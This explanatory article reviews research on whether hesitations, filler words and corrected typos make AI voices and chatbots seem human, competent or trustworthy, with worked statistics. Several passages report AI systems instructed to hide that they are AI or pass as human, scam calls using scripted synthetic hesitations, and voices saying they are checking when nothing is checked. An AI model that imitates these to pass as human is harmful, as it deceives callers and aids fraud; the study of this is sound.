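# Whether hesitations and small errors make AI speech more trusted or more humanlike

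## Hesitations, typos and the judgements people form from them

In ordinary conversation, people often say "um", stop halfway through a sentence, repeat a word or correct themselves, and when they type they hit the wrong key. Linguists call an interruption in the flow of speech a disfluency. Computer voices used to have very few disfluencies, and their even delivery was one way callers could tell that a machine had answered. Some AI voices of 2026 hesitate much as people do.

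Suppose a woman phones a pharmacy to ask about its Sunday hours. In the fluent version of the call, the voice replies at once, "We're open from ten until four." In the hesitant version, it pauses for a second and a half, then says, "Um, we're ... we're open from ten until five, sorry, until four." She learns the same hours either way, but after the hesitant answer she may well assume that a person picked up. She may feel that the speaker took some care over her question. She may also suspect that the speaker doesn't really know the hours, and ring another branch to check. These judgements are largely independent, so a designer who adds an "um" to make a voice more pleasant could change one without affecting the rest, or shift two in opposite directions.

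### The kinds of hesitation and error

The hesitant answer contains most of the relevant kinds. The wait before it is a response delay, which is silence in speech or waiting time in a text chat. "Um" is a filled pause, or hesitation sound. The other common one in English is "uh", which British writers often spell "er". A silent pause, meaning a gap within the speaker's own turn, separates the first "we're" from its repetition. "Until five, sorry, until four" is a self-repair, in which the speaker breaks off and corrects what they have just said.

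Writing has rough counterparts. A typo is a typing error, as in "see you at teh station". A corrected typo is one that the writer fixes in a following message, as when "helo" is followed by "*help". The asterisk marks a correction in chat. The parallel with self-repair is imperfect because a typist, unlike a speaker, can reread a message and fix it before the other person receives it.

How often people hesitate or stumble when they speak depends heavily on the situation. In *To Errr Is Human*, a study of several collections of recorded speech, the linguist Elizabeth Shriberg reports roughly 5 to 10 disfluencies per hundred words in natural English conversation, and under 1 in tightly constrained exchanges with a computer. She classifies disfluencies only by their surface pattern because, she says, their cause or function is difficult or impossible to determine. The woman on the phone, however,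 assumes a cause when she hears an "um".

### Why people hesitate

Most explanations of hesitations begin with planning. Speakers compose their sentences while already saying them, and the composing sometimes falls behind. In *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, Clark and Fox Tree (2002) give the example of a British academic, Reynard, whose answer to a colleague could have been "Mallet said he felt it would be a good thing if Oscar went". Reynard instead began with "Mallet said something about", abandoned it, replaced "Mallet said" with "Mallet was", repeated "if", and included four filled pauses. In *Disfluency rates in conversation*, Bortfeld and colleagues (2001) found that people were more disfluent when they directed a partner through a task and when they talked about abstract figures, as one would expect if planning is the cause.

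Finding a word is a special case of planning. Clark and Fox Tree cite an earlier experiment in which 25 students each gave one-word answers to 40 quiz questions. Asked in which sport the Stanley Cup is awarded, one student waited 1.4 seconds, said "um", waited another second and said "hockey". On average, answers came 8.83 seconds after the end of the question when students said "um", 2.65 seconds when they said "uh" and 2.23 seconds when there was no filled pause. Before they found the answer, the students apparently had some sense of how long the search would take, and their choice of sound conveyed this to the questioner.

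The same contrast appears in 50 British conversations where most speakers did not know they were being recorded. A further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29% of the time. Clark and Fox Tree argue from this that the two sounds are English words with meanings, and that speakers use "uh" to announce a minor delay and "um" to announce a major one.

Filled pauses also help people manage whose turn it is to speak. Silence invites the other person to start talking, so a speaker who needs time can make a noise to keep their turn. This old and popular explanation is incomplete, since people also say "um" to answering machines, when nobody is waiting to interrupt. A filled pause can also invite the other person to speak. In the British recordings, one applicant who was told at the end of an interview to expect a decision later said "and now I have to see the uh", and the interviewer finished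 the sentence with "Tutor to Women Students, and the secretary". On Clark and Fox Tree's account, the speaker uses the word only to announce a delay, and the listener works out from the situation whether the speaker wants to be left alone or helped.

Not everyone accepts that speakers mean anything by "uh" or "um". An older view treats "uh" as an involuntary symptom of trouble. Language Log's *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?* presents the matter as unresolved, with Finlayson and Corley (2012) against the idea of a deliberate signal. Clark and Fox Tree defended the idea again in a later guest post, *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*. The dispute matters less for what listeners infer, because either way a human "um" usually has some real difficulty behind it, and a listener can reasonably guess that it does. With a machine, whether that guess is reasonable depends on how the "um"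 came to be in its speech.

### How machines come to hesitate

Language models, the systems that write a chatbot's or voice assistant's replies, rarely produce hesitations without special instructions. In *Prompts versus Rules*, Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) had three models, none of them recent now (gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview), write a caller's next line at 299 points in recorded service calls. Without such instructions, the models produced at most 0.55 filled pauses, such as "um", per thousand words. The researchers, who work at the telephone-software company Dialpad, suspect that training models to give polished answers removes these pauses, but they could not check this on closed models. So when a voice built on such a model says "um", someone or something has usually added it.

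The most direct method is to write hesitations into the script, either by hand or with a rule. Wang and colleagues built a rule-based program for simulated callers, which companies use to test their phone agents. At its strongest setting, the program has a one-in-five chance of inserting a hesitation at each gap between words, just before the text goes to the speech synthesiser. Half of the insertions are an "um" or "uh", three in ten are a stuttered repetition such as "I- I need", and the rest are pauses. The program leaves phone numbers and email addresses alone so that the software at the other end can still recognise them. Placement is otherwise random, so an "um" occasionally falls between a verb and its object. The program doesn't take into account whether a word is hard or whether a speaker would still be planning what to say.

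A developer can also simply ask. The same team added an instruction to the model's prompt requesting filled pauses, repetitions and false starts, at three strengths from "occasionally" to "most sentences". The models complied, after a fashion. At the weakest strength they produced between 19 and 37 filled pauses per thousand words, depending on the model, and at the strongest between 35 and 75. They never produced a longer restart, and two of the three put more than half of their filled pauses on the very first word of the reply, after which the sentence ran on in perfect order. (The rule-based program put 11 to 16% of them there.)

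At half strength, the rule produces about 7 filled pauses and repetitions per hundred words, which is within Shriberg's range for conversation. At full strength it produces 13, which is above that range. The comparison is rough, because Shriberg counts more kinds of disfluency, and Wang and colleagues did not compare their output with human recordings. Still, it is evidently easier to produce about the right number of disfluencies than to put them in the right places.

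Making the "um" sound natural is a separate problem. Speech synthesisers learn from recordings, and people reading sentences aloud in a studio seldom hesitate. One remedy is to train the synthesiser on spontaneous speech. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) used such a voice, based on a man's spontaneous Irish English, in an experiment where an agent began its descriptions of pictures with "uh" or "um". Training on spontaneous speech makes the hesitation sound natural, but the researchers still chose where to put it.

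In the most recent approach, nobody decides where the voice hesitates. In October 2026 the payments company Block presented a research preview of a voice model called Dessa. According to Block's *Dessa*, the company trained the model from scratch on recordings of human conversation, with no text, and counts pauses and breathing among the things it had to learn. Dessa is "full-duplex", meaning that it processes incoming sound while it is speaking, so it can laugh or murmur agreement while the other person is mid-sentence. Block says that no one steers what the model says or how it says it. If so, Dessa hesitates because the people in its recordings did, and its pauses may well fall where a person's would. Whether anything like a search for a word causes them is unknown. The public evidence is also thin, consisting of a handful of clips that *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's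 gone* (Croucher, 2026) describes as hand-picked. That article's title gives one side of the ethical dispute over such voices.

OpenAI released GPT-Live, ChatGPT's new voice, on 8 July 2026. It combines several of these routes and has a far larger audience. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026) contrasts it with two predecessors. The original ChatGPT voice chained three models, one to transcribe the user's speech, one to write a reply and one to read it out, and was slow, with long pauses. Its successor handled sound in a single model but couldn't respond until the user fell silent. GPT-Live is full-duplex, like Dessa, and chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt.

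OpenAI advertises the "mhmm" and "yeah" that the voice produces while the user is talking. Linguists call these listening sounds backchannels. They aren't disfluencies, though they add to the same impression. In TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT’s new voice*, Becca Caddy reports hearing disfluencies too, including "umms" and "hmms", apparent breaths, and pauses halfway through a thought. This is one annoyed journalist's account and gives no rates, but it matches what the technology can do.

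Other companies can now tune these habits. OpenAI opened the model to outside developers with *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Developers can set its tone, pace and conversational style in a written prompt and put it on a phone line. The prompt for one sample character in OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, an easygoing brainstorming partner, requests "a relaxed, musing cadence, and little thinking pauses". Such a pause is an added hesitation, included for its effect on the listener.

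GPT-Live also has real delays to cover. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, it passes the question to a larger model and can keep talking in the meantime. Uberti and Malkani (2026), two of the engineers who built the system, write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the voice can keep the conversation going briefly but cannot hide an arbitrarily slow reply. An "um, let me see" that covers such a wait is a functional hesitation, like that of the student who was trying to remember hockey. People notice these waits quickly because the usual gap between speakers in human conversation is only 110 to 130 milliseconds, according to research cited by Wang and colleagues.

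It can be very hard for listeners to tell functional hesitations from added ones. OpenAI warns developers that a spoken "I'm checking that" does not confirm that any checking has begun. Some silences are accidental. Uberti and Malkani note that a delay anywhere in the network or the model can become an audible pause, which a caller could easily mistake for thought.

A language model doesn't type by hand, so a typo in its text comes from an instruction to include one, a program that inserted it, or a pattern the model reproduced from its training text. A delay before a chat reply, however, can be either real computing time or a programmed pause.

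### Six judgements that are easy to confuse

Researchers, designers and journalists often say that hesitation makes a voice more "natural" or more "trusted". Either word can cover several judgements, and the evidence differs from one to another. This section returns to the pharmacy call to consider each judgement separately.

| Judgement | Definition | In the pharmacy call |
|---|---|---|
| Identity judgement | A verdict on whether the speaker or writer is a human or a machine | Did a person answer the phone? |
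| Human-likeness | How much the speaker resembles a human, which people can rate even when they know it is a machine | How much like a person did it sound? |
| Mind attribution | Crediting the speaker with thoughts, intentions or feelings | Was it trying to remember the hours? |
| Perceived sincerity | How far the speaker seems to mean what they say | Was the "sorry" meant? |
| Perceived competence | How capable and dependable the speaker seems | Does it know when the shop closes? |
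| Reliance | Acting on the advice, measured by behaviour and not by a rating | Does the caller turn up at half past three without checking? |

The two judgements people most often confuse are identity judgement and human-likeness. Caddy knew that ChatGPT was a machine. Its "umms" did not change that belief, but they made it sound more like a person, and Caddy disliked it for that. Reliance, unlike these judgements, is something people do. A caller might describe the hesitant voice as dependable and still look up the pharmacy's hours online, or think poorly of it and drive over anyway because the pharmacy is close.

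The self-repair in the pharmacy call shows how a single cue could make a speaker seem more human but less competent. When the caller hears "until five, sorry, until four", she has a reason to think that a human is speaking. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices in scam calls, participants overwhelmingly treated filler words, pauses and small stumbles as marks of a human, even when the stumbles were synthetic. But the caller has also heard the speaker get the closing time wrong, which is a reason to think less of its competence. She might distrust both times, or she might put more faith in "four" because the speaker evidently caught the mistake.

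That reasoning needs testing, because the plausible guess about competence can be wrong. When Jacka and colleagues had people play a picture-naming game with a speech agent, ratings of competence and dependability fell during the game for the fluent agent but held steady for the one that said "uh" and "um". The hesitations made no reliable difference to ratings of human-likeness, where most people would have expected an effect.

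Listeners can judge the same recordings differently depending on what they are asked. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) played pairs of synthetic voices speaking identical lines. They asked half of their listeners which voice sounded more like a real person, and the other half which one they would rather talk to. On the first question, voices from the company Rime had a 68% chance of beating an average system, and Google's had a 33% chance. On the second, both had a 49% chance.

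## Whether hesitant voices are taken for human

Identity is the easiest of the six judgements to test. Researchers play people a voice, ask whether a human or a machine is speaking, and count the answers. They call this a Turing test, after Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Most Turing tests use typed conversation, where machines already do well. *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (Bradley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 convinced judges it was the human 73% of the time. Speech is harder for a machine because its voice has to sound human as well as its words.

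### A Turing test for speech

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, ran what they describe as the first Turing test for speech-to-speech systems, which listen to speech and answer aloud. They recorded volunteers talking to nine of these systems for 20 to 60 seconds at a time. The systems tended to introduce themselves as assistants, so before recording began a facilitator often gave them a role, such as a taxi driver or a friend just back from Europe, and told them not to mention that they were AI. The team threw out recordings in which a system revealed this anyway. For comparison, they collected conversations between two people, some newly recorded with the same opening lines and some from existing collections.

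Listeners judged the recordings in an online game. In each round they heard five conversations, decided whether the second speaker was a human or a machine, and earned points for correct answers. By 15 September 2025, 397 people had made 2,968 judgements. The table gives the share of judgements in which listeners answered "human".

| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 87% | 70% |
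| Kimi-K1.5 | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | not tested |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 22% | 22% |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 13% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 12% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 7% | 16% |
| iFLYTEK-Spark | not tested | 14% |

No system came near the 50% pass mark that Li and colleagues set. Real people were taken for human more often than any system, but still well short of 100% of the time. Listeners to the Chinese recordings mistook humans for machines 30% of the time.

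The English figures are probably imprecise. Listeners recognised human speakers 70.3% of the time across both languages, almost exactly the Chinese figure, so very few of those judgements can have been in English. The often-quoted range for machines, 7% to 31%, comes from the English results, while the Chinese range is 10% to 23%.

### What gave the machines away

To find out why the systems failed, Li and colleagues listed 18 features on which a speaker can seem human or mechanical, and had 36 graduate students rate the conversations on each from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like). The systems scored close to people on remembering what had been said and staying coherent, but worse on rhythm, stress and emotion. They also agreed, thanked and apologised too much, and talked as though reading from a formal document. Li and colleagues think the systems sounded artificial partly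 because they left out fillers such as "um", hedges such as "probably", and the sound of breathing.

That last finding is only weak evidence that an "um" would have helped. The raters' guidelines defined rare or unnatural fillers as machine-like and frequent fillers as human-like, so a system that never said "um" would score badly on this feature even if no listener in the game had noticed. Three experts then reviewed the ratings, knowing which speakers were machines, and changed 29% of them by an average of two points on the five-point scale. The experts may have corrected careless ratings, but knowing the right answer may also have biased their scores towards it.

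A system that never said "um" was usually also too polite and too even in its rhythm, so comparing whole systems cannot separate the effects of these faults, even with better ratings.

Li and colleagues also included 144 conversations in which speech synthesisers voiced both speakers from a script. For some scripts, a language model lightly reworded real conversations and was allowed to add filler words. For the rest, GPT-4o wrote new conversations and was told to include a few words like "um" and "you know". Listeners took the second speaker for human 36% of the time, compared with 16% for the nine live systems. A synthesiser called Nari, reading such scripts in English, was taken for human 38% of the time, the highest rate for any machine in the study.

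This result, too, fits the idea that fillers help, but it could also have other explanations. The synthetic voices were clones of the volunteers' own voices, the team added background noise from real recordings, and some of the wording came from real people. Even so, listeners identified the machine nearly two times in three.

The test provides little evidence about response delays because Li and colleagues evened out the gaps between turns in all the recordings, so that a slow network wouldn't influence the judges. They also dropped many human conversations with interruptions, since most of the systems could not interrupt. These changes made the comparison fairer but removed cues that a caller would have in a real phone call.

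### Tests of newer voices

The nine systems date from 2024 and 2025, and AI voices have improved since. The later evidence is scattered, and none of it comes from the same test.

The closest comparison comes from the customer-service study by Girard and colleagues, which also compared six newer commercial synthesisers with trained actors. Listeners heard an actor and a synthetic voice say the same words over a simulated phone line, and chose which sounded more like a real person. They picked the synthetic voice 19% of the time on average, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. Every synthesiser scored significantly below 50%.

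When Girard and colleagues compared the synthetic voices with one another, the one with more pauses between clauses was less likely to be chosen as human. These pauses came at punctuation marks, where someone reading aloud would stop, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that pausing sounds human. A person searching for a word is more likely to pause in the middle of a clause, and pauses there had no reliable association with which voice was chosen. The result is also only correlational.

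In live conversation, other cues can outweigh the voice. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people on video calls with AI agents instructed to present themselves as human. The participants did not know beforehand that they would meet an AI. Afterwards, 80.5% reported realising within ten seconds that they were talking to one, and only 1% said they never had. These figures may overstate detection, because asking participants how long they took to realise this revealed that the agent was an AI.

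The agents had synthetic faces, and unnatural movement was the cue participants mentioned most. They also took 3.8 seconds on average to start answering. Their speech was still noticeably fluent. In about the same speaking time, they said 46% more words than the humans, which Barrington and colleagues attribute to dense delivery and a lack of disfluencies. About 11% of the cues participants described concerned an appearance of perfection, which an occasional "um" might have reduced, though it probably wouldn't have made the faces more convincing.

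Synthetic voices do better where human speakers are fluent too. Coats (2026), in *Study*, reports a blind comparison in which 1,326 weekly radio listeners scored AI and human voiceovers almost identically. Professional voiceovers contain few hesitations, so a synthetic voice without them is at no disadvantage. People can find AI-generated faces more human than photographs of real people. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, looked for the same effect in cloned voices and did not find it, although the clones sounded realistic.

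There is less evidence on the voices that hesitate most like people. When OpenAI launched GPT-Live, it reported that people compared how natural the new and old voices felt in conversations of five to ten minutes, and strongly preferred the new one. It did not report whether people would mistake the voice for a person. Block released recordings of Dessa without a listening test. Li and colleagues' percentages may no longer hold for either voice.

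### Scam calls with a scripted "um"

*Can You Tell It's AI?*, the study of scam calls, comes closer to measuring the effect of hesitation because its researchers controlled the words. They wrote hesitations into four scripts for the opening of a scam call, one from a bank, one from a tax office and two announcing prizes. The supposed bank employee, for instance, says "Uh" before asking for the number on the back of a credit card, then "Um", then "This will this will help us secure your account". Two synthetic voices and two American men performed the scripts, once calmly and once urgently, giving eight synthetic clips and eight human ones. Twenty-two American listeners heard all 16 clips and judged each one "AI-generated", "human" or "uncertain".

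Listeners answered correctly 37.5% of the time. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI-generated" for five of the eight human clips.

The researchers also asked listeners to explain each answer, and sorted the explanations into 315 coded remarks. More than a third concerned interruptions in the speech: 28 mentioned filler words, 22 hesitations, 19 pauses, 17 stuttering, 14 breathing and 12 faltering. Listeners generally took these as signs of a person. One explained, "He faltered in the speech at least once". They took smoothness as a sign of a machine, and one described a human recording as "too flawless". The researchers call this the imperfection heuristic, the belief that people make mistakes when they speak and machines don't.

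This is good evidence of what listeners believe about hesitation, but it doesn't show that hesitation changed their answers, because the synthetic and human clips contained the same scripted hesitations. The results suggest that other features of the voices mattered a great deal. With the urgent version of the bank script, 59% of listeners took the synthetic voice for a human and 68% took the human for a machine, although both voices said the same "uh", "um" and repeated words. People do not always know why they reached a judgement, and a hesitation is an easy reason to give afterwards.

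The researchers also conclude that listeners did not distinguish natural disfluencies from synthetic ones, but their clips could not really test this. The men were reading a script that included the hesitations, so neither set of recordings was designed to include an "um" from someone searching for a word. Reading aloud may also explain why so many listeners thought the men were machines.

### Telling voices apart, and leaning towards one answer

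A score of 37.5% appears worse than guessing, and *Can You Tell It's AI?* describes it that way. But the same study reports a d′ of about zero, which is what guessing would produce. Knowing how researchers calculate d′ helps reconcile the two results.

The measure, pronounced "d prime", comes from signal detection theory and shows how well someone can tell two sources apart, separately from any bias towards one answer. This matters because a listener who calls every voice human will identify all the humans correctly, even if they can't detect machines at all.

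The calculation starts from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of AI clips that the listener labels AI. The false-alarm rate is the share of human clips that the listener also labels AI. A function called z converts each proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

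A suspicious listener who labels 84% of AI clips and 50% of human clips as AI has a d′ of 1 − 0 = 1. A trusting listener who labels only 50% of AI clips and 16% of human clips as AI has a d′ of 0 − (−1) = 1. They tell the voices apart equally well, but the suspicious listener is more inclined to label any clip as AI. A listener who applies the label equally often to both kinds of clip has a d′ of 0, and one who applies it more often to human clips has a negative d′.

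An unbiased listener who is right 37.5% of the time labels 37.5% of AI clips and 62.5% of human clips as AI. The corresponding z values are −0.32 and 0.32, so d′ is −0.64, which is not close to zero.

Much of the gap comes from the third answer, "uncertain", which the researchers counted as wrong when they calculated accuracy, although someone who gives it has not mistaken a machine for a human or the reverse. A listener who said "uncertain" a fifth of the time and otherwise guessed at random between human and machine would score 40%, not 50%.

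The study does not report how many answers were "uncertain", but the most common answer to each clip and the overall number of correct answers together imply that between 41 and 70 of the 352 were. Without them, listeners were right 42% to 47% of the time, which for an unbiased listener corresponds to a d′ between −0.38 and −0.16. The remaining difference could come from loose rounding or from averaging over listeners, but the study does not tabulate the hit and false-alarm rates needed to tell which. The more cautious conclusion is that these listeners could not tell the voices apart, since the evidence that they did worse than chance is much weaker than the headline figure suggests.

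The same formula gives a very different result for the speech-to-speech test. Li and colleagues' listeners correctly labelled 84% of the live systems as machines and wrongly labelled 30% of the humans, for a d′ of about 1.5. Against the synthesisers that read scripts with fillers, d′ was about 0.9. (Both values pool all the listeners, so they are approximate.)

Several differences could explain why the scam clips were so much harder. They lasted only 10 to 15 seconds and contained no conversation. The synthetic voices also read scripts that the researchers had written to sound human, while the live systems generated their own words and often sounded like eager assistants.

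### Changing only the hesitation

To test whether an "um" makes a voice more likely to be taken for human, an experiment would have to play the same voice saying the same sentence with and without it. Recent studies, including *Can You Tell It's AI?* and Girard and colleagues' study, mostly hold the hesitations constant and change the voice. Design Arena's *Audio Realism Bench*, a public ranking, does the same. Listeners hear two voices read the same line and pick the more human one. The scripts keep the disfluencies of the conversations they come from, and human recordings compete alongside the synthetic ones. Such a ranking can show which synthesiser says "um" most convincingly, but not whether saying it makes a voice seem more human.

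Few recent experiments vary only the fillers. In one that does, Jacka and colleagues' picture-naming game, "uh" and "um" made no reliable difference to human-likeness. But the players were rating an agent, not trying to work out whether a person was speaking. An "um" might do little for a voice already known to be synthetic but still lead an unsure caller to think the voice is human.

Fillers in odd places, like those produced by Wang and colleagues' language models and rule-based program, might sound stranger to a listener than fluent speech. So if a study found that one hesitant voice seemed no more human than a fluent one, a voice with better-placed fillers still might.

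### What happens when machines copy a cue

Even if hesitation sways listeners today, it may not reliably show whether a speaker is human. It is informative only if humans and machines hesitate at different rates. When almost no machines said "um", hearing it was strong evidence that the speaker was a person. That evidence weakens as more machines say it.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all callers are human, that 60% of humans say "um" in their first few sentences, and that a listener relies on this cue alone. The listener answers "human" after an "um" and "machine" otherwise.

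| Machines that say "um" | Chance that a caller who says "um" is human | Chance that a caller who doesn't is a machine | Listener's d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97% | 71% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 75% | 67% | 1.1 |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 43% | 33% | −0.6 |

In the first row, 60 humans and 2 machines say "um", so 60 of the 62 speakers who say it, or 97%, are human. By the fourth row, machines hesitate exactly as often as people, so hesitation doesn't help the listener tell them apart. In the last row, machines hesitate more often than people, and the listener would do better to guess that a hesitant voice is a machine. This could happen, because the rule-based program at full strength exceeded the normal human range.

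The table puts all machines in one group, but they will not all adopt hesitation at the same rate. Scammers gain a lot by passing for human and can choose a hesitant voice to do it, while a company whose assistant announces itself as an AI gains little. Hesitation is therefore likely to become an unreliable sign of a human speaker first in the calls where mistaking a machine for a person does the most harm, while it still works tolerably well on the average automated call.

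In a *Newsweek* commentary, Croucher argues that people could once tell instantly from a robotic voice that nobody was there, and that Dessa removes one of the last easy ways to know. Croucher is right that a caller can no longer safely assume that a voice is human just because it doesn't sound robotic. But a robotic voice is still good evidence of a machine, since few people sound like an old-fashioned answering system.

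Listeners can adapt, though perhaps slowly. One participant in the scam-call study suspected that someone might add breathing and background noise to an AI voice to trick listeners. In Li and colleagues' game, the players most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. Security training was less useful, evidently because knowing about phishing emails doesn't teach people how synthetic voices sound. The scam-call participants who had received training identified an average of 6.4 of 16 clips correctly, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

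Software may still be able to detect cues that no longer help listeners. Li and colleagues trained a model to score recordings on their 18 features and then classify the speaker as human or AI. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 73% for their human judges. It also identified 93% of the scripted synthetic conversations, although none were in its training data. The best of nine general-purpose AI models reached only 63%.

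People who still treat hesitation as a sign of a human speaker will also wrongly suspect humans who speak smoothly or read from a script, as many call-centre workers do. In the scam-call study, listeners did not reliably take a human speaker for human, even when the speaker read out every "uh" and "um" in the script.

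## Typos and corrections in text chat

Typos seem like the written equivalent of stumbles in speech. Experiments have found opposite effects on how human they make a chat partner seem. Westerman, Cross and Lindmark (2018), in *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot*, found that typos made a chat partner seem less human. Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, found that typos made a chat partner seem more human if it corrected them in the next message.

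The correction is the obvious difference, and probably the most important one. But some of the conflict also comes from researchers measuring "humanness" with very different questions.

### When nobody corrects the typo

In Westerman and colleagues' experiment, participants asked prepared questions to a "chatbot" operated by a researcher. Some answers contained typos and some contained capitalised words. The typos lowered ratings of humanness and other qualities. According to Bluvstein and colleagues' summary, participants also found a writer who made typos less intelligent and less socially attractive.

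In *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, Bührke, Brendel and colleagues (2021) had 228 people go through the steps of renting an e-bike, in German, with one of four chatbots. Two were plain and gave prompts such as "Enter the date:". The other two had a humanlike design. They introduced themselves as Laura, used emoticons and took longer to send longer replies, though they said they were not human. One chatbot of each kind made typing errors and never corrected them. The researchers based the errors on a 1964 classification of typists' mistakes so that they would resemble real slips. For example, Laura wrote "Heloo" and dropped a letter from "Hannover".

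The errors did not make either chatbot seem more human. Laura's humanness score fell from 6.50 to 5.76, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. The plain chatbot's score fell from 4.33 to 3.85, which could be chance. Laura's typos also weakened people's sense of human contact but made no reliable difference to ratings of the service.

Some participants blamed the developer, writing that typing errors were "a sign of unprofessionalism" and that the developer should improve the chatbot's language. This reaction is sensible because the chatbot had said it was a machine, so a person had presumably made the typo when writing its script. Laura's humanlike design did not prevent the drop, although Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Normality*, later found that such a design makes minor errors seem more normal.

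However, Bührke and colleagues calculated the humanness score from ratings of how humanlike, competent, conscientious and committed the chatbot seemed. A chatbot that misspells "Hello" could easily lose points for competence and conscientiousness without seeming less human. The experiment is therefore better evidence that uncorrected typos make a poor impression than that they make a chatbot seem mechanical.

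### When the writer corrects it

Some entrants to the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, put typos into their programs to help them pass for human. Bluvstein and colleagues asked 403 people to imagine a customer service agent who made and corrected several typos. The participants predicted much less interest in dealing with that agent than with one who made none (3.80 against 5.76 on a seven-point scale), and only 18% could think of a situation in which they would prefer an agent who made typos.

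The researchers then built Angela, a simple chatbot that looked for keywords and gave preset replies. They told participants only that Angela was a "research agent". To look like someone typing, the chatbot paused before each reply for a time that depended on the length of the participant's last message, displayed a notice that Angela was typing, and produced about seven characters a second. For half of the participants, it also made and corrected two typos, writing "helo" followed by "*help" and, a little later, "talking" followed by "*taking". In this experiment, Study 1A, people rated Angela's humanness at 3.99 out of 7 with the corrected typos and 3.27 without them.

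In Study 1B, trained research assistants played Angela from a script. Corrected typos again raised the rating, from 3.58 to 4.31. The research assistants scored lower without typos than the program did when it corrected its typos, though the two ratings come from different experiments.

Study 2 tested whether typos had to be corrected to make the chatbot seem more human. It used the chatbot again and added a third group, who saw the same two typos without the corrections. Humanness was 4.07 with corrected typos, 3.50 with uncorrected ones and 3.45 with none. The first figure was significantly higher than the other two, which were practically the same.

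When Bluvstein and colleagues asked participants afterwards what typo Angela had made, 38% of those who saw uncorrected typos could not answer correctly, compared with 15% of those who saw corrected ones. A correction draws attention to the mistake, so uncorrected typos may have had little effect because many readers missed them. This explanation is less likely, however, because the results were the same when the researchers excluded everyone who failed this check.

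In some copies of the paper, the researchers appear to have excluded 514 people from Study 2 because their chats exposed the workings of the program. The correct number is 51, and the 4 is a footnote mark. The footnote confirms this by dividing the 51 into groups of 44 and 7. Of the 603 people who completed the study, the researchers excluded these 51, 28 for careless answers, and 6 for technical problems, leaving 518 for analysis.

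Most of the 51 excluded participants had typed a question mark that triggered an irrelevant preset reply, which revealed that they were chatting with a machine. The results therefore apply only to chats without such an obvious error.

### How large the effect is

A gain of half a point on a seven-point scale could be large or small, depending on how much people's ratings vary. Researchers therefore often report a measure called Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average.)

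d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread of ratings within the two groups. Cohen's d, like the d′ of the voice experiments, expresses a gap in units of standard deviation, but Cohen's d compares two sets of ratings.

In Study 3, 386 participants watched a customer service agent's greeting appear line by line. In half of the greetings, the agent wrote "esle" and then corrected it to "else". The researchers told some participants that the agent was an AI chatbot, told others that it was a new human employee, and didn't tell the rest what it was. Among those told it was a chatbot, average humanness was 3.25 with the corrected typo and 2.53 without it. The pooled standard deviation was 1.20, so the difference of 0.72 gives a d of 0.60.

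The psychologist Jacob Cohen, who introduced the measure, suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the correction would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The effect was larger when people did not know what the agent was (d = 1.34, or about 83% of random pairs) and when they believed it was human (d = 1.10, or 78%). Telling people they are dealing with a chatbot, as some disclosure rules require, would therefore weaken the effect without removing it.

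The table gives the results of all of Bluvstein and colleagues' experiments. They report d for Studies 2 and 3 and Supplemental Study 2, and the other d values are calculated from their means and standard deviations.

| Experiment | What participants did | People analysed | Humanness, no typo | Humanness, corrected typo | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1A | Chatted with a program | 385 | 3.27 | 3.99 | 0.47 |
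| Study 1B | Chatted with a person | 190 | 3.58 | 4.31 | 0.47 |
| Study 2 | Chatted with a program | 518 | 3.45 | 4.07 | 0.36 |
| Supplemental Study 2 | Chatted with a program, mostly by choosing preset answers | 391 | 2.25 | 2.65 | 0.33 |
| Study 1C | Read a screenshot | 301 | 2.73 | 5.15 | 1.45 |
| Supplemental Study 1 | Read a screenshot | 815 | 2.44 | 4.08 | 1.07 |
| Study 3, identity unclear | Watched messages arrive | 130 | 3.14 | 4.97 | 1.34 |
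| Study 3, known human | Watched messages arrive | 129 | 3.78 | 5.30 | 1.10 |
| Study 3, known chatbot | Watched messages arrive | 127 | 2.53 | 3.25 | 0.60 |

(The totals for Study 2 and Supplemental Study 2 include a third group, who saw uncorrected typos.)

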